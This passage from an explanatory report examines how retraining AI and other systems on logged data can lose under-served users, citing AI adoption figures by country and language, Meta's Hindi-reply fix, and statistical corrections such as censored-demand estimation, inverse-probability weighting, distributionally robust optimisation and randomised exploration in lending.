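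None of these reports shows a group shrinking because of retraining. Few of the tests lasted long enough for a slow loss to build up. In a series of tests like Meta's, both groups consist of people who stayed through all the earlier versions, and each new version is compared only with the one before it. To measure the loop's effect, a company would have to divide its users at random, retrain on live use for only one half, and keep count of everyone in both halves, including those who leave, over many versions.

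## Surveys and usage records of who is missing

A company's tests of new versions cover only people who still use the product. Researchers also need data on whole populations to find out who is missing and why. The table shows how much different sources record about four kinds of people.

| Person | Developer's own records | Population estimate or survey |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried the system | Nothing | A non-user; a survey can ask why |
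| Tried it and left | Early conversations, then nothing | A non-user, unless a survey asks about past use |
| Uses it but gives no feedback | Conversations | A user |
| Uses it and gives feedback | Conversations and ratings | A user |

A developer can use inactive accounts to identify people who left, but can't count those who never opened an account. Population estimates usually combine the two groups.

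People who give feedback also differ from those who don't. For example, users of Meta's character chatbots often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, which someone who quits halfway never reaches. Groups may differ in how often they rate. If speakers of one language have 10% of the conversations but rate half as often as everyone else, they supply only about 5% of the ratings.

### How many people use AI

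The broadest figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymised usage data from its own platforms, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The estimates depend heavily on those adjustments where few people use Microsoft's products. Our World in Data, which republishes the estimates, warns that they are especially uncertain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

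The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was over 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 33% in the United States. The table compares the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, with the Global South.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference (points) | Ratio |
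|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Use has grown by about a quarter in both groups since the first half of 2025. The gap that Microsoft describes as widening has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed.

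OpenAI's figures seem more hopeful. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in Africa, Asia and countries with low scores on the Human Development Index. In *From asking to doing* (2026), the company says the adoption gap is closing. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in its ranking of countries by messages per person in the second quarter of 2026.

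The two companies' accounts are compatible. If use rises from 1% to 3% in one country and from 20% to 30% in another, it triples in the first and grows by only half in the second, but the gap between them widens from 19 to 27 percentage points. Neither growth rates nor rankings show the size of a gap. OpenAI also counts only one product, and only the plans that individuals sign up for. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says that counting only these plans understates use at work and in education.

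### Sex, age and income

In early 2023, about 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users had typically male first names, but by autumn 2025 women had overtaken men, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT*. This is the clearest evidence against a retraining loop that always favours the existing majority, because such a loop should have made the original imbalance worse. However, the loop works through differences in quality, and ChatGPT may never have served women much worse than men. In that case, the change doesn't show what happens to people for whom the product works badly.

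The worldwide figure also averages over large differences between countries. Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali have the highest concentrations of use by people with typically masculine names. OpenAI infers sex from names, and leaves out countries where it can classify the names of fewer than half the active users.

Use is spreading among older people too. Over the past year, the share of messages from people over 35 rose in nearly every country, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. These figures cover only users who told OpenAI their age.

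Users in poorer countries may come from a narrower part of the population. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, sampling up to 250 users per country. People in poorer countries were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for schoolwork (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per person), while leisure use was more common in richer countries (+0.69). One explanation they offer is that students adopt AI first and poorer countries are at an earlier stage of adoption. If so, a developer's logs from a poor country would contain many homework questions but few of the questions a farmer or shopkeeper there might ask.

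### Whether the worst-served languages are the least used

Daepp and Slaughter compared how often each language appeared in the Copilot data with how well 15 language models did in that language on MMLU-ProX, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Average scores were 64.6% for 12 languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for 12 languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for five African languages. Languages that scored below about 65% generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, even those with as many speakers as Arabic, and African languages hardly appeared.

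Some people who speak those languages did use the chatbot. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population that knows English. Some users may have switched to English because the chatbot was poor in their own language, like the dialect speakers who change their voice for a speech recogniser, or the chatbot may have attracted mostly people who already knew English well. The logs look the same either way, and the developer gets few examples in the languages where they are most needed.

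More recent figures suggest that this can change. Over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Spanish and Portuguese are the most common of these languages, followed by Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Comparing these figures with the Copilot data doesn't show a trend, because the two cover different products and OpenAI didn't sample its users by country. The million-user cut-off also excludes most of the world's languages, including any that are disappearing from the logs.

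The quality gap has closed in at least one language. Microsoft's report gives these scores for Japanese on two versions of the same kind of test, the second of them harder:

| Model | Test | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | MMLU | 89% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | MMLU-Pro | 85% | 87% |

Japanese has a great deal of text online, so a developer can improve a model's Japanese without relying on text from chatbot users. This isn't possible for a language with little text online.

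None of these usage figures can show whether speakers of a particular accent or dialect are missing. OpenAI assigns each person a single language, so it counts a speaker of African-American English as an English user. Metzger and colleagues measured accent gaps in speech recognition, but the usage figures here don't show how many people with each accent use the products.

### How much of the absence poor quality explains

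People may stay away from AI because it works badly for them, but also because they have no internet connection, can't afford it, don't trust it or don't need it. Legal restrictions can also prevent people from using it. OpenAI, for example, doesn't operate in every country.

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to separate language from some of these other causes. They classified 147 countries and economies by how much online text exists in the dominant language. In countries where that language has little or no online text, such as Ethiopia and Cambodia, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

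Most of the 11.4-point difference between the two groups of countries is associated with poverty and poor infrastructure. After adjusting for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, Misra and colleagues estimated that 12.1% of people in the low-resource countries would use AI without the language disadvantage, instead of about 10%. That is about 20% more users, but it accounts for only 2.1 points of the difference.

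The estimate is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 38% more users, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just included zero. Few countries with well-resourced languages are otherwise similar to countries with low-resource languages, so after weighting, the comparison group provides only as much information as about 21 countries would.

The true effect of language could be larger or smaller than estimated. Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as high-resource countries because of their dominant national language, although many people there mainly speak others. Such cases would make the effect look too small. But the analysis doesn't account for education or digital skills. If those are worse in the low-resource countries, the estimate for language includes some of their effect.

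Differences in digital skills could explain much of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South. In the first quarter of 2026, people in the North were 1.79 times as likely to use AI as people in the South. Microsoft's report estimates that 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in the South. If everyone who uses AI has those skills, about 39% of skilled people in the North use it and 32% in the South, a ratio of 1.23. This is a rough calculation because the figures cover different years and age ranges. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. A better model in their language wouldn't reach them until they had electricity and an internet connection.

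Misra and colleagues didn't measure quality directly either, but inferred it from the amount of text online. That amount may also be correlated with other obstacles, such as low literacy or a lack of local apps. They found no significant change in the language gap between 2024 and 2025. A feedback loop would tend to widen the gap, but one year of data is too little to rule one out.

A sudden improvement in a model gives a better test, because a country's income and electricity supply don't change as quickly. The closest example is South Korea, where the share of people using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the number of users for every 100 working-age people rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with 18% worldwide. Microsoft names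 better performance in local languages as a key reason for the growth.

That may be right, but other things changed as well, including new image tools and national policies in Japan. The share of users also rose by more than 30% in Mongolia, Iran and Laos, and the multilingual benchmark that Microsoft cites doesn't cover Mongolian, Persian or Lao. Models may have improved in those languages too, or something else may have attracted people across the region. The earlier Microsoft report named Laos as a country with a low-resource language where fewer people used AI, even after adjusting for income and internet access, yet the share of users in Laos has been growing faster than the world's.

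### From errors to leaving

The mathematical models of departure assume that errors drive people away. Country statistics can't test this, because a growing total can hide heavy losses. If a chatbot has 100 users in some language, and 40 of them give up while 60 new users join, the total still rises by 20%.

Statistics about loyal users can also hide how many people left. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at first. The figure excludes anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days, and OpenAI doesn't say in its note on the data whether people who quit later count as zero or drop out of the average. Daepp and Slaughter excluded Copilot users with fewer than five conversations, because they wanted to study people who found it useful. They describe the excluded group as a large fraction of users, and it would include anyone who tried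 Copilot in their own language, got a bad answer and never came back.

The surveys of speech and typing tools described earlier don't record whether anyone left. To link errors to people leaving, a researcher would have to follow newcomers from their first message, record which answers failed, and see who stopped using the tool. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because people with difficult questions get more wrong answers but may also need the tool more and put up with more errors. Random assignment would solve this, for example by giving half of the new users in one language a model that is better in that language. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of improved models as a natural experiment. This is more practical for outsiders, but the effect of a release is harder to separate from everything else that happens at the time.

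People's reasons for not using AI are hard to survey because the possible answers overlap. A Yoruba speaker who tried a chatbot in Yoruba and got nonsense might truthfully answer that they have no need for it, and the survey would then record a lack of need when the cause was poor quality. A useful survey would include questions about whether the person had ever tried the product, in which language, and what happened.

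### Meta's Hindi replies

Meta found in its own data that its character chatbot was serving Hindi users poorly, and it largely fixed the problem. Nie and colleagues report that the model often answered Hindi messages in English. Sometimes it also added an unrequested English translation.

The reward model was biased towards English responses to Hindi messages, so training the chatbot to raise its scores would have encouraged the fault. The chatbot's own past replies may also have reinforced it. In a separate experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. If logged Hindi conversations already contained English replies, training on them could have led the chatbot to copy those too, though Nie and colleagues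 don't report testing this.

Meta repaired the chatbot with new training examples built from failures in live conversations, and corrected the reward model's bias with extra comparisons. On a set of test cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and the share with unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. Meta deliberately chose hard cases, so ordinary Hindi users would have met these faults less often than the initial rates suggest.

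Nie and colleagues don't say how Meta first noticed the problem, but the repair depended on people who were still writing in Hindi. The fault was also unusually easy to detect, because a program can check whether a reply is in the same language as the message more easily than it can check whether the Hindi is natural or the advice makes sense in India.

Hindi also has hundreds of millions of speakers, and Misra and colleagues class it as a language with a moderate amount of text online. A smaller language might produce too few failures to learn from. And if Hindi speakers had switched to English after getting English replies, as many Copilot users may have done, the number of mismatched replies would have fallen even if nobody had fixed the problem.

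## Corrections that use only the data already held

Meta could repair its chatbot's Hindi replies because people were still writing to it in Hindi. When people or outcomes are missing from the records, a developer can try to estimate what the records would have contained. Several methods do this without collecting new data, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the missing data.

### Repairing censored sales

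The newspaper seller whose orders collapsed knew that demand was exponentially distributed, but mistook average sales for average demand. If the till also records which days sold out, the seller can correct the average:

$$\text{estimated mean demand} = \frac{\text{total sales}}{\text{number of days with papers left over}}.$$

At the seller's first order, 91.6, sales average 60 a day and papers are left over on 60% of days, so the estimate is 60/0.6 = 100, which is right. By the fifth round of the collapse, the order is 23.4, sales average 20.8 a day and papers are left over on 20.8% of days. The estimate is still 100, so the seller could have recovered at any point. Leaving out the sold-out days would be worse than making no correction, because the days with leftovers are the slow ones. At the first order, they average only 39 sales, compared with 60 across all days.

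This correction depends on the assumed shape of demand. If demand were really spread evenly between 0 and 200, the same formula would give 154 at the first order instead of 100.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator doesn't need to assume such a shape, because it shares out the weight of each sold-out day among days with larger sales. But it does assume that stock levels were unrelated to demand. No day has sales above the largest past order, so any weight left at that point can't be shared out this way. The version that Kumar and Mouchtaki analyse assigns it to the highest possible demand. The seller who always ordered 50 had leftovers on 39% of days and knew that demand never exceeds 300. The estimator therefore puts the other 61% of the weight on 300, and the seller orders 300. If the hidden demand is barely above 50, this wastes about $100 a day, whereas an order of 136 could never have lost more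 than about $34.

Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, turn the earlier check on past sales into a complete method. The seller looks at the days with the largest past order, finds the share that ended with leftovers, and decides what to do by comparing that share with the critical ratio.

- If the share is clearly above the ratio, the seller orders the matching percentile of past sales.
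- If it is clearly below, the seller places the order with the smallest possible worst-case loss, as in the example of 136 papers.
- If it is too close to call, the seller repeats the largest past order.

If 65 of 100 such days end with leftovers and the critical ratio is 0.6, the result is inconclusive, because 65% is only about one standard error (five percentage points) above the ratio. As the number of days *N* grows, the gap between the method's worst-case loss and the lowest that any method could guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.

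Airlines call this kind of correction unconstraining, and it can remove one of the two causes of their spiral. In the 100-seat flight simulated by Kleywegt and colleagues, it would have led the airline to the best protection level. About half of the first flights would have left with empty seats, which is enough to estimate the 30th percentile of high-fare demand. It would not have helped the 60-seat airline, whose plane never sold out.

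### Modelling what people choose

To remove the other cause, an airline has to forecast how customers choose among the tickets on sale. Talluri and van Ryzin illustrate this with the multinomial logit model, which gives each ticket *j* a weight *w*<sub>j</sub> for its attractiveness. If *S* is the set of tickets on sale, the probability that a customer buys ticket *j* is

$$P_j(S) = \frac{w_j}{1 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i},$$

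where the 1 stands for buying nothing. Suppose the full fare has a weight of 1 and the discount a weight of 2. If only the full fare is on sale, half of customers buy it. If both are, a quarter buy the full fare and half buy the discount. An airline with this model expects full-fare sales to halve when it opens the discount, so it doesn't mistake the drop for a fall in demand.

Airlines rarely see the customers who look and don't buy. Talluri and van Ryzin estimate their number by dividing time into short periods with at most one customer each. Their algorithm first calculates the probability that a customer arrived in each period without a sale. It then re-estimates the arrival rate and the weights that describe how customers choose, treating those probabilities as counts of customers, and repeats both steps. For example, suppose two tickets are on sale, a customer arrives in half of the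 periods, and a quarter of customers buy neither ticket. Then 12.5% of all periods have a customer who buys nothing and 50% have no customer. A fifth of the periods without a sale therefore have a customer, so the algorithm counts each one as a fifth of a customer.

They tested this in a simulation with 185 seats and ten fares. When customers weren't very sensitive to price, the choice model earned 12% more than a standard method that already made a rough allowance for people buying a more expensive ticket, even though it filled 74% of seats instead of 90%. When customers were very sensitive to price, the two methods earned almost the same. The simulated customers followed the logit model exactly, so the 12% shows what the method can gain when its assumptions are right.

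Sales data alone may not be enough to estimate both how often customers arrive and how likely they are to buy. Suppose an airline offers one type of ticket and makes a sale in 30% of periods. Customers might arrive in 60% of periods and half of them buy, or arrive in 40% and three quarters of them buy. Similarly, a chatbot might have few conversations in Welsh because few of its potential users speak Welsh, or because many do but find it useless.

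The airline must also have varied which tickets it offered. Once the 60-seat airline has spiralled all the way down, it always offers the discount and sells no full-fare tickets. If it has kept only recent records, a logit model with a separate weight for each ticket will set the full fare's weight to zero. The airline will then forecast that nobody would pay 400 even if that were the only ticket, although all 50 customers would. Finally, Talluri and van Ryzin's model leaves out customers whose choices depend on their own past, such as someone who stopped looking after a bad experience. AI products are likely to lose people this way.

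### Weighting the cases that remain

Inverse-probability weighting makes each recorded case stand in for similar ones that are missing. If each member of a group has probability *π* of appearing in the data, those who appear each get a weight of 1/*π*. With a probability of 0.1, the weight is 10, so ten recorded members count as 100. A group with probability zero can't be weighted because it has no recorded members.

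In the speech recogniser example, 95% of majority speakers and 70% of minority speakers stayed after the first round. Weighting the remaining 855 majority speakers by 1/0.95 and the remaining 70 minority speakers by 1/0.7 makes them count as 900 and 100 again. The average errors return to 7.5% for version A and 7.6% for version B, so the developer keeps version A, which is better for the minority.

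To weight the records, the developer must know which group each person belongs to and how likely each group was to stay. The developer must also assume that, within a group, those who stayed are like those who left. If the 30 minority speakers who left had stronger accents, and version A would get 60% of their requests wrong, the group's true error rate would be 39%, but the weighted records would still give 30%.

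Large weights also make estimates vary widely from sample to sample. If a group has 100 members and each appears with probability 0.01, about 37% of samples include nobody from the group. In the rest, the recordings of each member who appears are counted 100 times.

The same ideas apply to reward models. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat a prompt and its two responses like the drug in a medical trial, and the person's choice like the outcome. A developer needs coverage to predict choices between responses that nobody has compared. No data set can contain every possible text, so the paper requires coverage only of features, such as whether a response is truthful or follows instructions.

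Researchers tested what happens when two features nearly always occur together. They made artificial preferences that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three quarters. Then they trained reward models on sets of responses in which the strength of the correlation between the two features varied.

| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy, new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy, new pairs with a negative correlation |
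|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who tested the model only on typical responses would miss most of the damage. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that users who write their own prompts determine which responses they see. For example, medical experts ask harder questions, get more technical answers and are more likely to prefer them. In a second experiment, one group of raters judged helpfulness and another judged harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models tested were less than 55% accurate at predicting that group's choices on the other kind. All three did better when the training data mixed the prompts, and a model trained to ignore the type of prompt did best.

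These experiments changed the data and the design of the reward model but did not test weighting. Weighting could not add evidence about a rare style of answer. If the style has won nine of its 20 comparisons with the common one, counting each comparison 500 times still leaves it with 45% of the wins.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Developers of speech recognisers often don't know their users' accents, so they can't calculate weights for each group. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which doesn't need to know the groups. It looks at all the ways of reweighting the data within a certain distance of the original, finds the one with the highest average loss, and chooses the model that makes this worst average as low as possible:

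$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P) \le r} E_Q[\text{loss}(\theta)], \qquad D(Q,P) = E_P\!\left[\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

Here *P* is the original data, *Q* is a reweighted version, and *q*/*p* is the weight on each example. *D* is the chi-square distance between the two, and *r* is the largest distance allowed, called the radius. Hashimoto and colleagues show that, to protect a minority group with a share *a* of the data, it is enough to set

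$$r = \left(\frac{1}{a} - 1\right)^2.$$

One of the allowed reweightings then puts all the weight on that group, so the group's average loss can't exceed the highest average loss across those reweightings. The radius is 16 for a group with a 20% share and 81 for one with 10%.

Such a large radius also allows many reweightings that don't correspond to any group. A radius of 81 allows all the weight to go on any 1.2% of the examples, and a radius of 16 allows it to go on any 5.9%. A developer who wants to protect a tenth of users may therefore get a model designed for the worst 1.2% of recordings, which might be the ones with traffic noise. By direct calculation, a radius of 1/*a* − 1 would be enough to protect a group that makes up a share *a* of users, which is 4 for a 20% share and 9 for a 10% share. The method would still be conservative, because the worst-served tenth of recordings may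 not all come from one group. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the bound is tight when everyone in a group has a similar loss, and loose when a well-served group has a few very bad cases.

In practice, training ignores every example with a loss below some threshold and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 1, losses of 1, 2 and 4 count as 0, 1 and 9.

The method doesn't work if the loss records only whether an answer was right or wrong. In the recogniser example, the worst reweighting puts as much weight as it can on the errors, regardless of who experienced them. With a radius of 81 it can put all the weight there, so both versions have a worst-case error of 100%. If the radius is small enough for their worst-case errors to differ, the method favours the version with fewer errors overall. Among the 925 who stayed, that is version B, which is worse for the minority. Hashimoto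 and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which Hu and others had pointed out the same year, and train with graded losses instead.

Under the paper's model of retention, the method also protects a group in later rounds if the worst average stays low enough. Suppose a group supplies 20% of newcomers and no group keeps more than 90% of its members. The group's share of users will stay above 10% if that share starts above 10% and the group always keeps more than 80% of its members. A company would need to know the retention rates to check this, and the guarantee fails if the group stops supplying newcomers.

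The autocomplete experiment that supplied the retention estimates described earlier also compared ordinary training with the robust method. The researchers trained ten simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 366,361 tweets. They used each method with five different shares of tweets in African-American English (10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%). For each combination of model and dialect, fifty paid participants each retyped ten tweets and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers used the ratings and retention estimates to simulate how the user base would change over time.

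In the simulation, the robust method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, and slightly lowered the figures for Standard American English. These results are encouraging, but the retention figures are based on what participants said they would do, and each participant used only one fixed model. With 50 people per combination, a retention figure of 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points before any smoothing.

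Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an attacker who submits bad data can look just like a badly served minority, in which case their method would prioritize reducing the attacker's losses. They consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Bounding the missing outcomes

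A lender may be able to say that a refused applicant's chance of repayment lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Valdrighi and colleagues use such limits to repair the lender's retraining loop. For accepted applicants, the lender uses the ordinary loss. For the rest, it uses a worst-case loss,

$$\bar{\ell} = \ell_0 + \log\left(e^{\,l\Delta} + e^{\,u\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \ell_1 - \ell_0,$$

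where *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> is the model's loss if the applicant would repay and *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> its loss if not. The expected loss changes in a straight line with the chance of repayment, so it is highest at one of the two limits. The logarithm is a smooth stand-in for the larger of the two. If the lender knows nothing about an applicant, *l* is 0 and *u* is 1, and the loss is lowest when the model estimates a 50% chance.

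Their counterexample, in which everyone would repay but the lender refuses 90% of applicants, shows how much the result depends on the limits. Ordinary retraining pushes the parameter *θ* to its maximum, while the right value is 0. With limits of 0 and 1, direct calculation gives a much closer value of about 0.105. But the refused group's estimated chance of repayment is then 47%, just under the cut-off, so the lender still refuses all of them. If the lender knew that at least 70% of that group would repay, retraining would give *θ* = 0 and everyone would get a loan.

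To get narrower limits, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repayment. A constant, *L*, is the most that the chance can change per unit of difference between applicants. If accepted applicants of some type repay 80% of the time and *L* is 0.15, an applicant one unit away must have a chance between 65% and 95%. Accepting a new type of applicant can narrow the limits but never widen them.

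They prove that one round of this method gives a model close to the one the lender would get with every label. For logistic regression, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

$$\kappa = \frac{R}{\gamma}\, E\big[(1 - O)(u - l)\big],$$

where *O* is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for others, *R* is the largest size of an applicant's features, and *γ* measures how sharply curved the loss is. If the lender refuses half of its applicants and the limits are 0.1 apart, the expectation is 0.05. The population may also react to the model. If retraining with every label would shrink the distance to the stable solution by a factor *η* each round, the robust version ends up within *κ*/(1 − *η*) of it, taking the largest *κ* over all models. The theorem doesn't show that the method settles down, and it ignores sampling error.

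In a simulation based on American credit scores, a lender retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. The limits for refused applicants narrowed to averages of 0.16 and 0.24. The final parameters were a distance of 0.212 from the solution found with every applicant's label, closer than those of any competing method, and the loss was close to that of the full-label solution. Adding accepted cases from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining hardly helped. A doubly robust estimator, which combines predicted labels with inverse-probability weights, diverged, probably because a fixed cut-off gives some applicants no chance of acceptance. In versions where credit scores reacted more strongly, a method that filled in the missing labels also matched the full-label loss, though its parameters were further from the full-label solution.

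The lender in the main simulation knew that the true *L* was 0.15. Assuming a value 50% too high increased the distance to 0.282. A value 50% too low reduced it to 0.159, but the guarantee may fail because some true chances of repayment could lie outside the limits. A real lender can't work out *L* from accepted applicants alone. When the researchers estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287, almost twice the true value. Using that estimate raised the distance to 0.363 but increased the loss by only 0.001.

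### Filling in labels to control unfairness over time

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses predicted labels to keep a lender fair as its decisions change the population. Measuring fairness on accepted people alone can be useless. For example, one common standard requires that the same share of people who would repay get a loan in each group. Among accepted people, that share is always 100%, so the lender always looks fair.

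They therefore predict the label of everyone the lender refuses. For the gap in repayment rates between groups 1 and 0, the result is

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0,$$

where *r* is the share of a group that the lender refuses and *ε* is how far the predictions overestimate repayment among them. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 65% of group 0 would repay. If the lender refuses half of group 1 and overestimates their repayment rate by ten points, with no error for group 0, the measured gap is zero. To guarantee a true gap of at most five points, it is enough to keep both the measured gap and the prediction error term within 2.5 points.

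The lender can't observe *ε*, so the paper estimates it by weighting accepted people to resemble refused ones. It pools all past policies to avoid very large weights. For example, someone with a 10% chance of acceptance under each of ten policies had a 65% chance of being accepted at least once.

The resulting algorithm, SELLF, did well in three simulations, each using a different fairness standard. The table gives the average gap between groups in each simulation, against a target of 0.05.

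| Simulation | No fairness rule | Fairness rule, accepted cases only | Fairness rule, all labels | SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bail | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| School admissions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Some of this success may come from collecting labels instead of predicting them. SELLF makes its decisions partly at random, and a penalty on large weights makes it more likely to accept people it would otherwise refuse. In the lending simulation, it accepted more applicants than the fairness rule that had all the labels.

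### What the held data can test

Each of these corrections makes up for the missing data with an assumption: that demand has a certain shape, that customers choose by a certain rule, that those who left resemble those who stayed, that groups have a minimum size, or that repayment can change only so fast. Two populations can match in every recorded case and differ in all the others, so no analysis of the records can establish which population they came from.

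A developer can still use the records to see when a correction must rely on its assumption. Hssaine and Sinclair's seller can test whether past orders were large enough, and a lender can list the kinds of applicant it has never accepted. A developer can also repeat the calculation under several assumptions, as Valdrighi and colleagues did with *L*. The missing data may not matter much if the decision stays the same, but if it changes, the developer needs outside knowledge or new data to choose between the assumptions.

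## Corrections that collect the missing data

When existing records aren't enough to settle a decision, somebody has to collect new ones. A newspaper seller can do this by ordering more papers than the current estimate suggests.

### Ordering more in order to learn

Suppose the seller trades for two days and demand is the same on both. There is a 70% chance that it is 50 papers and a 30% chance that it is 100. As before, a missed sale costs 60 cents and an unsold paper 40 cents. For a single day, the best order is 50, with an average loss of $9. But 50 papers sell out whether demand is 50 or 100, so the seller doesn't learn which it is and loses another $9 on average the next day.

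Ordering 51 papers adds only ten cents to the first day's average loss. If a paper is left over, demand is 50, and otherwise it is 100. The seller can then order exactly the right number on the second day, so the extra paper saves almost $9.

If unsold goods are worthless the next day, the best order is never smaller than the one expected to cost least today. A smaller order would be expected to cost more today and would reveal less about demand, since sales from a larger order also show what the smaller one would have sold. *The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information* (Ding, Puterman and Bisi, 2002) stated this result, but *A Note on “The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information”* (Bensoussan, Çakanyıldırım and Sethi, 2009) credits the first correct proof to Lu, Song and Zhu in 2008. *Stalking Information* (Lariviere and Porteus, 1999) shows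 that a retailer may even hope not to sell out, because leftover stock reveals the exact demand, while selling out only suggests that demand is higher.

The result is different for nonperishable goods. *Dynamic Inventory Management with Learning About the Demand Distribution and Substitution Probability* proves that the best stock level is often below the level that looks cheapest today, partly because unsold stock can leave the seller with too much later. Even so, the seller should stock more when missed sales go unrecorded than when they are recorded.

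Ordering extra stock to learn about demand often gains little if the seller already knows the general form of demand. *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* finds that the gain is often a fraction of a percentage point for one family of demand distributions. The gain is substantial only if the seller is very unsure about demand, demand varies little from day to day, and the order that looks cheapest is likely to sell out. The two-day example meets all three conditions. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) estimates that not seeing missed sales costs about ten times as much as ignoring what the seller could learn from an order. A shop might therefore do better to record what customers asked for but couldn't buy.

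A seller who doesn't know the form of demand has more to gain. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculate the worst-case regret of the Kaplan–Meier method when ten of 100 past orders were large enough to reveal all demand. If the other 90 covered 70% of the highest possible demand, the regret is within 50% of what a standard method achieves with 100 full observations. If they covered 90%, it is within 12.5%.

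A chatbot company can do the same with a usage limit. If most free users reach their limit of 20 messages a day, it can give a random 1% of them 200 messages a day for a week. It should choose them at random because users who ask for more messages probably want to send more than other users do.

### Accepting some cases at random

A lender can collect the missing data by approving some applicants the model would refuse. A bad loan costs money once, but its repayment record can improve every later version of the model. The lender should choose these applicants by lottery and record each one's chance of acceptance. If loan officers chose the applicants who seemed promising, the new data would again depend on their unrecorded impressions.

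Suppose the lender accepts, at random, 2% of 10,000 applicants it would otherwise refuse. Each of the 200 new borrowers then represents 50 applicants. Inverse-probability weighting usually requires an assumption about why data are missing, but here the lender knows why because it made the random selection itself. If 40% of the new borrowers repay, the estimated repayment rate for all 10,000 applicants has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The lender can limit its losses by accepting, say, 10% of applicants just below the cut-off and 1% of those far below it, with weights of 10 and 100.

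Accepting some applicants at random may not fully correct the model unless they are also given more weight in retraining. In Valdrighi and colleagues' example, every applicant would repay, but the lender refuses 90% of them. If it accepts one in a hundred of the refused applicants at random and retrains without weights, direct calculation shows that the parameter *θ* falls only from 5 to about 2.4. The refused group's estimated chance of repayment is then 8%, still far below the cut-off of 50%. If each random acceptance counts 100 times, *θ* returns to 0 and everyone gets a loan.

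Real records can have gaps just as large. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined 390,644 applications to the American company LendingClub from 2012. Of these, 180,903 had recorded credit scores below 660, and none of those led to a loan. Somebody would have to lend to a few such applicants to learn how they would repay.

### Choosing which responses to compare

A developer can also choose which responses people compare, instead of drawing pairs at random. If a chatbot uses a rare style in 0.1% of its responses, only about 20 of 10,000 random comparisons will pair it with the common style. The developer could request 500 such comparisons instead.

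Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, automate the choice. For each batch of prompts, their system goes through five steps:

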